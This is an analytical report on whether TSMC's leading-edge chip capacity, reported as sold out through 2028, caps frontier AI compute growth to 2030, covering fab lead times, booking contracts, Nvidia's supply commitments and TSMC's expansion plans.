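# Does chip-factory capacity booked years ahead cap the growth of frontier AI compute to 2030?

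## What must be made before AI compute can grow, and how long does it take?

Large AI models are trained and run on accelerators, chips built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are all accelerators. These companies design the chips and hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication.

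Accelerators are made at the leading edge, the newest manufacturing processes in volume production. At TSMC in 2026 those are the 5, 3 and 2 nanometre families, or N5, N3 and N2. According to press reports in 2026, these lines were sold out through 2028. That might limit the growth of AI computing power ("compute") until 2030, or it might only determine which companies get a supply that is still growing. The outcome depends largely on lead times. A lead time runs from an order, or from a decision to add capacity, to finished output. In this industry it can range from a few months to longer than the time left before 2030.

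### From wafer to working server

An AI accelerator must first be designed, which takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The designers work from a kit of specifications that the foundry supplies for one process, so they cannot simply send the same files to another foundry.

The foundry then makes the logic chip, the part that does the calculating. It starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 mm across, and builds the circuit in layers. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, wash away part of the coating and etch the material underneath. For leading-edge chips, this requires an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The whole sequence has hundreds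 of steps. Because the machines treat the entire wafer at once, the industry measures factory capacity in wafers started per month.

One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator chips, called dies at this stage. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset of chip components, 50–85% of dies made with advanced processes typically work, and the share falls as dies get larger. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks.

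Meanwhile, other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic chip and feed it data. The three producers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The amount of HBM per accelerator has climbed fast, from 80 GB on Nvidia's H100 to 288 GB on its B300. HBM also uses some foundry capacity. In its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, TSMC listed HBM base dies, the bottom layer of the stack, among the products that use its N3 lines.

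Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory on one base. Virtually all high-end accelerators use CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's main version. The HBM must be ready before packaging starts, and a failed package wastes a good logic die and its memory. Epoch AI puts the yield of the most mature CoWoS variant at 95–99%, so failures are fairly rare. The finished chip then goes through final tests, including a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. Testing can also hold up output. In July, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that testers were in short supply because some customers' products now need more of them.

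An accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging, so whichever is scarcest is the binding constraint on how many accelerators can be made. More of anything else would not increase production while that shortage lasts.

Before a packaged chip can be used, manufacturers must mount it on a board and assemble the boards into servers and the servers into racks, which then go into a data centre with networking, cooling and a power supply. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its component cost estimates include the board and final assembly but leave out rack-scale and data-centre equipment such as networking, cooling and power delivery. The estimates therefore cover chip production and give little indication of how many chips are running, which can be far fewer than the number made. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, probably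 for Chinese customers who were waiting on export approval. Wei said on TSMC's July call that the company checks the progress of AI data centres, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in inventory.

### Weeks to make a chip

Epoch AI's analysis of 2025 supply counts back from shipment to estimate when each accelerator used scarce factory capacity. It puts logic die fabrication roughly 16 weeks before shipment, packaging roughly 8 weeks before, and the need for HBM at least 8 weeks before. With those lags, accelerators shipped in 2025 used wafers from about September 2024 to August 2025.

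The 16-week figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's detailed method uses 10 weeks for logic, with a range of 8 to 14, and its list of common questions gives 12. The figures probably differ partly because they are measured from different starting points. The 10 weeks start from the completed wafer, because Epoch AI infers wafer supply from TSMC's revenue on shipments, so they exclude the time the wafer spends in the factory. For packaging, Epoch AI uses 8 weeks throughout, with a range of 6 to 10 in the detailed method. All of these are typical durations from public industry sources, not from TSMC's production records.

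The disagreement hardly matters for a question about 2030. Whichever lag is right, a foundry with spare capacity and a finished design could probably turn a large order into accelerators within a year. The lag does matter near the end of 2030. If it is 16 weeks, wafers from after early September won't become accelerators until 2031.

### Years to build a factory, and longer for a new process

TSMC has no spare capacity at the leading edge, so a large increase requires new factories ("fabs"). Wei said on TSMC's April call that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp, or reach full output. The total is three to five years, so a fab that TSMC approves in late 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. A fab approved after 2027 could not reach full output by the end of 2030, even on the fastest schedule.

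In January, TSMC (2026) planned to spend $52–56 billion on capital investment during 2026. Wei expected this spending to add almost nothing to output in 2026, a little in 2027, and more in 2028 and 2029. In the meantime, TSMC is getting more wafers from its existing factories by raising productivity and converting N5 tools to N3.

Wei has a commercial reason to stress how slow all this is. He gave the April figures partly in answer to a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a chip factory of his own, and "no shortcuts" is a convenient message for the dominant supplier. The dates of individual fabs give his claim mixed support. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by January 2026 but expected high-volume production only in the second half of 2027, even on an accelerated schedule. Fitting out and starting up a completed building therefore takes most of two years. However,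 *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October call, reports that a newly announced N3 fab in Tainan is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. Either work had begun before TSMC announced the fab, or the company can build faster than its own rule of thumb at a site it already runs.

A new manufacturing process takes even longer. A14, the successor to N2, is due in volume production in 2028. Wei said in July that developing such a technology, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. On that schedule, a process started in late 2026 would be ready in 2031 at the earliest, so the accelerators made in 2030 will use processes that already exist or are in development.

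Data centres have long lead times of their own. On TSMC's January call, Wei said cloud companies had told him that they started work on their power supply five to six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. This account is second-hand, and it comes from buyers who wanted him to make more chips. It still illustrates that a long lead time need not delay companies that start early enough.

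### Flow, stock and training compute

"AI compute" can refer to several quantities, and they need not grow at the same rate.

Compute flow is the computing power of the accelerators made in a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates it from financial reports and company disclosures. Flow depends on the number of wafers, the accelerators per wafer and the performance of each accelerator, so it can grow even when wafer output does not. One study that IAPS cites found that the performance of AI chips doubles every 28 months, or grows about 35% a year. The gain per wafer is probably smaller, since newer accelerators tend to use more silicon each. Improvements in the manufacturing process provide only part of that gain. TSMC expects its A14 process to fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area than its N2 process does.

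Compute stock is the computing power of all accelerators in use. Each year's flow adds to it and retirements subtract from it:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + flow − retirements

In an invented example, annual production doubles from 1 unit to 2, 4 and then 8, and nothing is retired, so the stock reaches 15 units. If production then stays at 8 units a year, the stock still grows to 23, 31 and 39 over the next three years, which is growth of 53%, 35% and 26%. Holding production flat would therefore slow the stock's growth over several years without stopping it, at least until retirements caught up.

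Frontier training compute is the number of calculations, in floating-point operations (FLOP), that developers use to train the largest models. It equals the number of AI chips in a training run multiplied by their speed in practice and the length of the run. According to IAPS, an Epoch AI analysis attributed about 40% of the past growth in training compute to more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer runs. Because the factors multiply, it seems natural to read these percentages as shares on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase would then come from about 2.5 times as many chips, each 1.9 times as fast, running 2.1 times as long. Longer runs need no extra factory output, but developers can't lengthen them indefinitely and still release models at a reasonable pace.

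A developer can also give its largest training run a bigger share of the stock. According to IAPS, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was reportedly trained on 25,000 Nvidia A100s, and Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million of the more advanced H100s in 2024. A run on 25,000 H100s would have used less than 2% of that year's shipments, which left plenty of room for the largest runs to grow faster than the stock. There is less room at the scale of the 400,000-chip supercomputer that OpenAI was planning with Oracle. Training compute could also stand still while the stock keeps growing, if developers use most of their new accelerators to serve users.

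### What a "ceiling" on chip supply can mean

People who call chip supply a ceiling on AI may have any of these claims in mind:

- Fixed output: factories cannot make more AI chips than customers have already booked. (A booking here is any advance claim on capacity, from an informal forecast to a prepaid contract.)
- Slow growth: supply can grow, but more slowly than AI compute has been growing.
- Allocation: total supply is elastic, but a given developer cannot get more of it.

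News that TSMC is sold out fits all three, so it can't tell us which is right. They need different evidence.

The argument that chip output is fixed rests on factory lead times. It is strongest for 2026 and 2027, when little of the new investment will have produced anything, but even then output can grow somewhat. TSMC describes its capacity as very tight, yet it expects sales to grow 44% in dollar terms in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (October 2026). Some of that growth comes from a higher average price per wafer. An analyst on TSMC's January call estimated that this price had risen around 20% in each of the previous two years, partly because more of the wafers were leading-edge. If the same happened in 2026, 44% more revenue would mean roughly 20% more wafers. AI companies can also take logic wafers from other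 users, which requires no new fab. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2025, but over 90% of CoWoS packaging and HBM. More logic wafers would therefore be of little use to them without more packaging and memory.

The slow-growth claim compares how fast supply will grow with how fast compute has grown in the past, so lead times alone can't settle it. A shortage can't settle it either, because buyers can want more than they can get at the going price even while supply is growing at record speed. Wei said on TSMC's July call that the gap between demand and supply was "very big", but declined to put a number on it. Testing the claim requires estimates of how many wafers, packages and memory stacks the industry will add each year, and how much computing power each will yield. Of the three claims, this is probably the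 most important for forecasts, because it could be true even if every planned factory opens on time.

Contracts and chip deliveries show how supply is allocated. According to Wei, TSMC works with its customers to divide wafers between CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. He had said in April that the company does not play favourites. He also told analysts that he believes each customer's account of its own demand, but added: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." In practice that means TSMC applies its own judgement to the requests instead of building enough to meet their total. A developer could therefore receive less than it asked for even in a year when total output rose steeply. If output barely moved, a developer with large enough bookings could still grow quickly, but everyone behind it in the queue would get less.

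## What does it mean that a foundry is sold out through 2028?

The claim that TSMC is sold out through 2028 comes from anonymous sources in press reports of March 2026. The Korea Herald's *TSMC fully booked at 2nm through 2028, opening door for Samsung* attributed it to "industry sources". Chosun's *Samsung secures Tesla, NVIDIA orders as TSMC faces AI-driven demand surge* credited the *Economic Daily News*, a Taiwanese newspaper, "and other sources". Both South Korean articles are mainly about Samsung and its chance to win TSMC's customers.

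Both articles also name Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Apple as the companies filling TSMC's production lines. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026), which summarizes Taiwanese press reports from the same month, names the same four. The outlets are probably repeating one account, so the three articles shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

The claim is also narrower than its usual wording. The Korean articles are about N2, the newest of TSMC's three leading-edge families. PC Gamer's *TSMC is reportedly sold out until 2028* retold Chosun's story but described TSMC's capacity as a whole as "totally booked out". Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, a newsletter article from late February, cites bank analysts who thought N3 was sold out well into 2027. The date is unclear because Chosun wrote that capacity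 for 2028 was effectively gone, but also that N2 was booked "until 2028", which could mean only to the end of 2027.

### The factory that customers have already reserved

Reports disagree about how much of TSMC's fourth Arizona fab, due to start mass production around 2030, is already booked. TrendForce, citing the *Economic Daily News*, reported that customers had gradually reserved the next three Arizona fabs. Their interest had since spread to the processes after 2 nanometres, "suggesting" that they had booked a fourth fab as well. Chosun reported this inference as fact, calling the plant "fully reserved" before construction, while The Korea Herald called it "largely reserved". The outlets also disagree about what the plant will make, with PC Gamer reporting N2 chips and Chosun something more advanced.

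The idea goes back at least to May 2025, when The Asia Business Daily reported in *TSMC's New U.S. Plants Already Fully Booked* that major clients had secured volumes at the third Arizona plant and at three more that TSMC planned to build later.

A normal purchase order for a fab like this would be hard to write, since the price, the start date and perhaps even the process are undecided. An understanding that certain customers will come first seems more likely. TSMC has not committed itself either. On its July call, Wei declined to give a firm schedule for its latest $100 billion of Arizona investment and said the timing would depend on the market and customer demand.

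TSMC's public statements are more modest. At the company's 2026 annual meeting, according to All About Industries, Wei said the new Arizona plants were fully booked until the end of 2027. He had given almost the same date more than a year earlier, at a March 2025 press conference covered in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Arizona chip fab production is sold out through late 2027*. If customers had been booking later and later years as the shortage deepened, one might expect the date to have moved. Perhaps it hasn't moved because Wei was talking only about the first fabs on the site, or because he counts only the firmer bookings.

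On the July call, Wei said he expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, but was "not very sure" whether it would dip along the way.

### How a customer books wafers

Culpium's account of the booking process, which also rests on anonymous sources, suggests how firm a 2028 booking can be. Customers tell TSMC how many wafers they will need each quarter. TSMC plans its capacity and tells each customer how much it will get. Customers then lock in the production schedule by paying for that capacity. The payment deadline was about six months before manufacturing began. Fabrication and packaging take another four to six months, so a chip designer has to commit up to a year before delivery.

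On that timetable, payment for a wafer that enters the factory in January 2028 is due around July 2027. An ordinary customer could therefore have "booked" 2028 capacity in March 2026 and not had to pay for more than a year. For a fab that opens in 2030, payment would normally be more than three years away. Large customers may have signed longer contracts with different terms. Culpium reported that some were already booking two to three years ahead, but it didn't describe their terms.

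Culpium also found that TSMC was still taking orders in late February and urging customers to apply for N2 capacity as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027. Large allotments were close to sold out for two years, but smaller ones were still available. Customers could also ask for a "hot lot", a rush order that carries a large premium and no guarantee. The remaining capacity may have sold within a month, or "almost booked for two years" may have become "fully booked through 2028" as the story passed from one outlet to the next.

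### Who pays if demand falls

"Booking" can mean several kinds of promise, which the table lists from weakest to firmest. Contracts vary, so the last column gives only the usual position.

| Form | What the customer promises | Who bears the loss if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Nothing. It tells the foundry what it expects to need. | The foundry, if it has built for the forecast |
| Allocation | Little. The foundry sets capacity aside and expects an order to follow. | Mostly the foundry, until the customer orders |
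| Purchase order | To buy a stated quantity by a stated date | The customer for work already done; the cancellation terms decide the rest |
| Prepayment | To hand over money before production | The customer, up to the amount it can't recover |
| Take-or-pay contract | To pay for a minimum quantity even if it takes less | The customer, up to that minimum, provided it can still pay |

A long-term agreement has no fixed place in this ranking because it may contain a take-or-pay clause or be little more than a signed forecast. Its length is therefore a poor guide to how binding it is.

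Even a purchase order can sometimes be cancelled. In annual reports from before the AI boom, Nvidia said it could generally cancel manufacturing orders if it paid the costs its suppliers had already incurred. Those costs are significant for a wafer halfway through production, but close to zero for one due to start in two years.

Orders also bind the seller. Nvidia's component and manufacturing costs have risen, but it has honored the prices in orders it had already accepted from customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, this is one reason the company expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027.

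Chip designs, as well as legal terms, tie customers to a foundry. A company that has spent years preparing a chip for N2 can't easily take it elsewhere. Wei said on the July call that choosing a foundry was nothing like buying milk from one 7-Eleven and then trying the next store. A forecast from such a customer is good evidence that it will use TSMC, but weaker evidence of how many wafers it will want, because it can keep the same design and order half as many.

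During the shortage of 2021 and 2022, customers prepaid TSMC to retain capacity, and its accounts listed several billion dollars of these payments as "temporary receipts from customers". TSMC has little need of their money now. In the second quarter of 2026 it generated about NT$783 billion in cash from its operations, spent NT$496 billion on capital investment, and ended with the equivalent of $110 billion in cash and marketable securities. Wendell Huang, its chief financial officer, attributed that quarter's rise in short-term liabilities mainly to money owed to suppliers and accrued expenses, and didn't mention customer prepayments. If TSMC asks for prepayments again, it will probably be to make customers keep their commitments.

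### What Nvidia has committed to buy

Nvidia's accounts show firm commitments more clearly than anything TSMC has said. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments stood at $390 billion on 25 October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion six months earlier.

Nvidia also disclosed when it expects to fulfil them. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027.

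| Period | Commitments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2026 to January 2027 | $69 billion | 18% |
| Fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027) | $203 billion | 52% |
| Fiscal 2029 (roughly calendar 2028) | $92 billion | 24% |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $26 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's results and guidance imply revenue of a little over $400 billion in fiscal 2027. It expects revenue to grow 75% in fiscal 2028, at a gross margin of 72–73%. The goods it sells that year would therefore cost it roughly $200 billion, close to the $203 billion it has committed to spend. The comparison is approximate because Nvidia buys some parts in one year and sells them in the next. Still, it seems to have covered most of what it expects to need in 2027. For 2028 it has committed to less than half as much, though it will presumably need more.

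So the firm commitments of Nvidia, TSMC's largest customer, decline in 2028, the year that press reports describe as sold out. The part that concerns TSMC must be smaller still, because the $390 billion also covers memory, packaging and substrates (the boards that chips sit on). The reports could still be right, since Nvidia may hold large allocations for 2028 that it hasn't yet committed to buy. Until it commits, though, it could give up some of that capacity at little cost.

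Some outlets report larger totals, but these don't measure chip orders. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* gives $518 billion, which includes cloud contracts and data-centre leases. Tom's Hardware arrives at $540 billion by adding guarantees and agreements with cloud providers.

Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear agreements to buy memory. These agreements extend further ahead than was normal a year earlier. In December 2025, for instance, Micron said it had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. A longer agreement should move risk from the memory maker to Nvidia. The headline figure doesn't show how much risk moves, which depends on whether the price is fixed and whether Nvidia has to pay for memory it doesn't take.

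### Why the requests add up to too much

Customers have an incentive to ask for more than they need when a supplier is rationing. Suppose two companies each need 60 wafers, and a foundry that can make 100 divides them in proportion to requests. If both ask for 60, each gets 50. If one asks for 90 instead, it gets the 60 it needs and its rival gets 40. The rival then asks for 90 too, and they are back to 50 each. The foundry now has requests for 180 wafers, although the two companies need only 120. If it built enough capacity to meet those requests, a third of that capacity would sit idle.

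Supply-chain researchers call this shortage gaming. It works best when a request costs nothing and the supplier divides its output by a predictable rule. TSMC asks for payment before production and uses its own judgement to divide the wafers, so it should have less of this problem than the foundry in the example. But a long queue encourages customers to over-order, because they know less about their needs six quarters ahead and asking for too much is safer than asking for too little.

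Wei said that all his customers' truths put together are "not a truth". He explained that the customers were all "very aggressive", as a chief executive's job requires, and he didn't accuse any of them of gaming.

Honest customers can also overstate total demand because they are competing for the same sales. Suppose a cloud company plans to buy 100 accelerators, and two chip designers each expect to win 70 of them. Either could be right, but TSMC receives requests for 140. This may be why TSMC also consults the cloud companies, who know how many chips they intend to buy altogether. But the cloud companies' plans can also add up to too much, because they are competing for the same users and may all expect to win.

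Wei gave only an outline of how TSMC corrects for this. It makes one estimate from individual customers' requests and another from the market as a whole, then checks both against the progress of data centres. He gave no figure for the discount, and admitted that the judgement "might not be correct". The evidence from 2026 suggests that TSMC has been too cautious, if anything. Its forecast for sales growth that year rose from 30% around the time of its annual meeting to slightly more than 40% by July and 44% in October. Higher prices may explain part of the change. Even so, TSMC would probably not have needed to raise its forecast twice if it had been taking its customers at their word.

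### What happened to the bookings of 2021

During the pandemic shortage, GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes less advanced chips, was in much the same position as TSMC is now. Its chief executive said in October 2021 that its capacity was sold out through the end of 2023. Revenue rose in 2022 but fell by about 9% in 2023, even though that year's capacity had supposedly been sold in full. Some customers took fewer wafers than their contracts required and paid fees for doing so, which softened the loss for the foundry but didn't keep its factories full.

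Booking capacity early can be costly for a buyer if demand falls, as Nvidia found. In the quarter that ended in October 2021, it paid suppliers $1.64 billion in advance to secure future capacity. Demand for its gaming products then fell sharply, and in August 2022 it announced charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory and related reserves.

TSMC also scaled back its plans. In April 2021 it said it would invest $100 billion over three years. It planned to spend $40–44 billion in 2022 alone, but cut that to about $36 billion in October 2022. It attributed roughly half of the cut to a weaker outlook and half to late equipment deliveries. It also postponed a 7 nanometre line planned for Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan. Its revenue fell by about 9% in dollar terms in 2023. The first Arizona fab slipped from 2024 to 2025, but TSMC blamed that on a shortage of skilled workers, so not every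 delay in this period can be counted as a response to lost orders.

TSMC invested nearly $97 billion of the $100 billion it had promised over three years: about $30.0 billion in 2021, $36.3 billion in 2022 and $30.4 billion in 2023. The downturn changed what TSMC built and when much more than it changed how much TSMC spent. On the July 2026 call, an analyst asked for another three-year figure like the one from 2021. Huang gave no number, saying only that spending would be much higher than in the previous three years.

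The earlier shortage is an imperfect precedent. It was spread across phones, PCs, cars and games consoles, where buyers had stockpiled both cheap and expensive parts. Today's shortage is concentrated in AI, and the buyers include some of the richest companies in the world, which makes default less likely. But because of that concentration, a fall in AI spending would hit most of the order book at once, whereas in 2022 and 2023 some markets stayed strong after others had collapsed.

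Bookings also understated demand. In 2023, while much of the chip industry still had a surplus, demand for AI accelerators jumped and TSMC ran short of CoWoS packaging. Customers hadn't reserved enough because few had foreseen the need.

### Can bookings raise supply?

There is a good argument that bookings increase chip-factory capacity as well as divide it among customers. A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and loses money if it stands idle, so a foundry will build less if it doubts that customers will buy the output. A firm order that moves some of this risk to the customer can make a larger factory worth building. On this argument, TSMC will eventually produce more if customers book more of its future output.

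Nvidia behaves as if this were true. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in November 2025 that suppliers could "take it to the bank", referring to Nvidia's balance sheet and its ability to make long-term commitments, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*. A year later Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, indicated that it could offer suppliers prepayments or other financial help to speed up their expansion. Hardwareluxx reports agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor and billions more in investment at SPIL, both packaging companies, to expand advanced packaging.

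Some of these deals could move capacity from one customer to another. Kinsus, which makes substrates, is due to raise the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level. Some of that increase may come from new lines, and some from lines that now serve other buyers. Only a supplier's total output would show how much of the capacity is new.

Bookings probably have an effect at TSMC too, but it is harder to isolate. In July the company raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, citing strong customer demand. It has also been adding output while sold out. According to All About Industries, it produced about 4.3 million wafers across all processes in the first quarter of 2026, up from 3.3 million a year earlier.

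Orders placed in late 2026 for wafers in 2027 or 2028 come too late to lead to a new fab, given how long one takes to build. They mainly determine who gets the output of fabs that TSMC approved earlier, plus any extra output TSMC can get from its existing lines. Orders for 2029 and 2030 could still lead TSMC to build more, if they arrive soon and are firm enough for TSMC to believe them. Few firm orders for those years seem to exist at present. Only $26 billion of Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments falls after January 2029. TSMC therefore has to decide how much to build for those years largely on its own estimate of demand.

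## How much can TSMC add while it is sold out?

TSMC's sales are rising steeply in 2026 even though it has no leading-edge capacity to spare. Revenue rose from $40.2 billion in the second quarter to $46.7 billion in the third, and TSMC forecasts about $53.3 billion for the fourth, according to 张's account of the October call. That would be growth of a third in six months. Part of the growth comes from higher prices, but TSMC is also making more wafers, which it can do in several ways, some much slower than others.

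### More wafers from the factories it has

The quickest ways to add capacity need no new building and can take effect within months. On the July call, TSMC listed three: raising productivity in all its fabs, converting N5 tools to N3, and sharing work among its N7, N5 and N3 lines. (N7 is the 7 nanometre family, a generation older than N5.) TSMC didn't say which steps it moves between lines, but the upper layers of wiring are the obvious candidates, because they are much coarser than the transistors and older tools can make them. Moving those layers to an older line frees the newer one for work that only it can do.

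TSMC has published no figure for what any of these methods adds, but its revenue by process gives a rough idea. N3 went from 30% of wafer revenue in the second quarter to 33% in the third, while total revenue grew 16%. This means N3 sales rose about 28% and N5 sales fell about 1%. No new N3 fab opened in that time, so this is roughly what one would expect if TSMC were converting N5 lines to N3.

The 28% probably overstates the growth in N3 capacity. Phone makers stock up before their autumn launches, and TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% that quarter. TSMC also sold some wafers from stock. Its inventory fell from 87 days to 82, which it attributed to higher shipments.

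Converting tools to N3 also reduces N5 capacity. Nvidia's H100 and B300 both use processes from the N5 family, so a conversion can take wafers from one accelerator to make another. Because N3 needs more processing steps, the same tools will probably produce fewer wafers than before. Conversion can still be worthwhile, since an N3 wafer holds more circuitry and sells for more. Productivity gains don't take capacity from N5, but they tend to come in small steps.

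### Equipping buildings that already stand

Most of the extra output in 2027 and 2028 will come from fabs that TSMC has already built or started. Once a building is finished, fitting it out and starting it up takes one to two years. These are the dates TSMC gave in October:

| Fab | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, several phases | N2 | Began in late 2025, still ramping |
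| Tainan, first new fab | N3 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | N3 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | N3 | 2028 |

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) describes the Arizona fab as a 2 nanometre plant, but TSMC listed it with its 3 nanometre (N3) projects.

TSMC's largest expansion is in N2. In April, TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026) reported that five N2 fabs would start ramping up production that year and that TSMC was doubling the pace at which it adds advanced capacity. The five fabs may not be at five separate sites, because TSMC often counts each phase of a large site as a fab.

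The N3 fabs are more surprising, because TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target and puts its money into the next one. N3 entered volume production at the end of 2022, so the second new Tainan fab will open when the process is more than five years old. TSMC presumably expects N3 demand to last well into the 2030s, or at least long enough to pay for the tools.

JPMorgan expects TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and another 175,000 in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*, a Taiwanese news report. The bank describes this as two to three times the historical average, which implies that TSMC used to add capacity for around 58,000 wafers a month each year.

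TSMC's total output was about 1.4 million wafers a month in the first quarter of 2026. JPMorgan's figures would add about 8% to that in 2027 and 11% in 2028. In the past, total capacity grew by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean account of the October call. Leading-edge capacity will grow much faster than total capacity because TSMC plans to put most of the new capacity there.

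### New sites

A new site takes three years or more, so any site TSMC starts now will add little supply before the end of the decade. Wei said in October that TSMC had sent teams to Texas to assess possible locations. The extra $100 billion for Arizona brings TSMC's planned investment there to $265 billion. Wei said the extra money will pay for "probably additional four or more fabs", a count that includes packaging plants.

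TSMC could save some of this time by moving into a building another company has built. It is discussing such an arrangement with Musk's Terafab. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that they have announced no agreement and disagree about who would run the plant. Wei insists that TSMC run any fab it uses. Musk has said that TSMC could sublease part of Terafab "but nothing more than that", according to Focus Taiwan. He hopes to begin his own volume production there in the second half of 2028, so the building may not be available much sooner than one of TSMC's own.

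On the October call, Wei said TSMC had nearly 20 projects under way, with 13 in Taiwan and another five or six abroad, according to the transcript in 张's article. 张's summary in the same article says nearly 25, but the regional counts add up to 18 or 19, so nearly 20 must be right. Observer also gave that figure later that month. Some of these projects are packaging plants, so the number of new wafer fabs is lower.

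### How the plan grew during 2026

TSMC has enlarged its plans several times since January.

| Date | Capital budget for 2026 | Capacity plans |
|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion | Second Arizona fab to start volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| April | Close to $56 billion | N2 and A16 to grow about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028; N3 and N5 together about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027 |
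| July | $60–64 billion | Both growth rates now "bigger"; another $100 billion for Arizona |
| October | $60–64 billion | N2 family to more than double in 2027; second Arizona fab due in the third quarter of 2027; extra N3 fab in Tainan due in the first half of 2028 |

A16 is a version of N2 that delivers power through the back of the wafer. The two growth rates come from a chart that TSMC showed at its technology symposium. When an analyst cited them in July and asked whether they still held, Wei replied, "Now is bigger," and declined to say more.

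At 70% a year, N2 capacity would grow to 2.9 times its 2026 level by 2028. Under the October forecast, it would more than double in 2027 alone. If TSMC had only brought its old plan forward, N2 capacity would need to grow by less than 45% in 2028 to reach that 2028 level. Wei's answer suggests that TSMC has also raised its target.

N2 is growing from a small base, though. It brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 61% for N3 and N5 together. If N2 output doubles in a year and N3 and N5 output grows by 25%, the combined output of the three, weighted by revenue, would grow by about a third. This estimate is rough. Weighting by revenue counts N2 too heavily because its wafers are expensive, but both growth rates are out of date and probably too low.

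TSMC expects its AI business to grow faster than that. In January it forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would rise by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, which would multiply it roughly nine to ten times. In July, Wei said only that growth would be "stronger than what we said before". If leading-edge capacity grows by around a third a year, AI companies will have to make up the difference by taking wafers from other products or paying more for each wafer.

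The rise in the capital budget overstates the rise in capacity, because some of the money covers higher prices. Wei gave growing demand as the main reason for the July increase and more expensive tools as the second. If tool prices had gone up by 5%, for example, nearly $3 billion of the $8 billion increase would have added no capacity. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October call, reports that materials and labour have also become more expensive, although TSMC says most of its spending still reflects long-term demand.

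Tools may also be getting harder to get. In July, Huang said TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. In October, he acknowledged that tool supply was tight, while repeating that TSMC prepares well ahead with its suppliers. TSMC's capital spending fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third. Late tool deliveries could explain the drop, but quarterly spending is uneven, so a single drop is weak evidence of delays.

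TSMC has not given a budget for 2027, but it has promised to spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than the roughly $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. 张, citing Bloomberg, gives 2027 forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, with an average of $75 billion among the institutions surveyed. JPMorgan expects $90 billion in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028. On its figures, TSMC would spend about $260 billion from 2026 to 2028, more than two and a half times the previous total.

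TSMC's capital budgets for 2027 and 2028 will affect its 2030 output more than its 2026 budget will, because capital spending has most of its effect two or three years later. Much of the new capacity for 2030 will therefore come from spending that TSMC has not yet formally committed to and can still raise or cut.

### What happened when packaging was sold out

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew quickly even while it was reportedly sold out. Press reports described it as fully booked for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's benchmarks put it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, an increase to between four and nearly six times its starting level. At the midpoints, capacity more than doubled each year on average.

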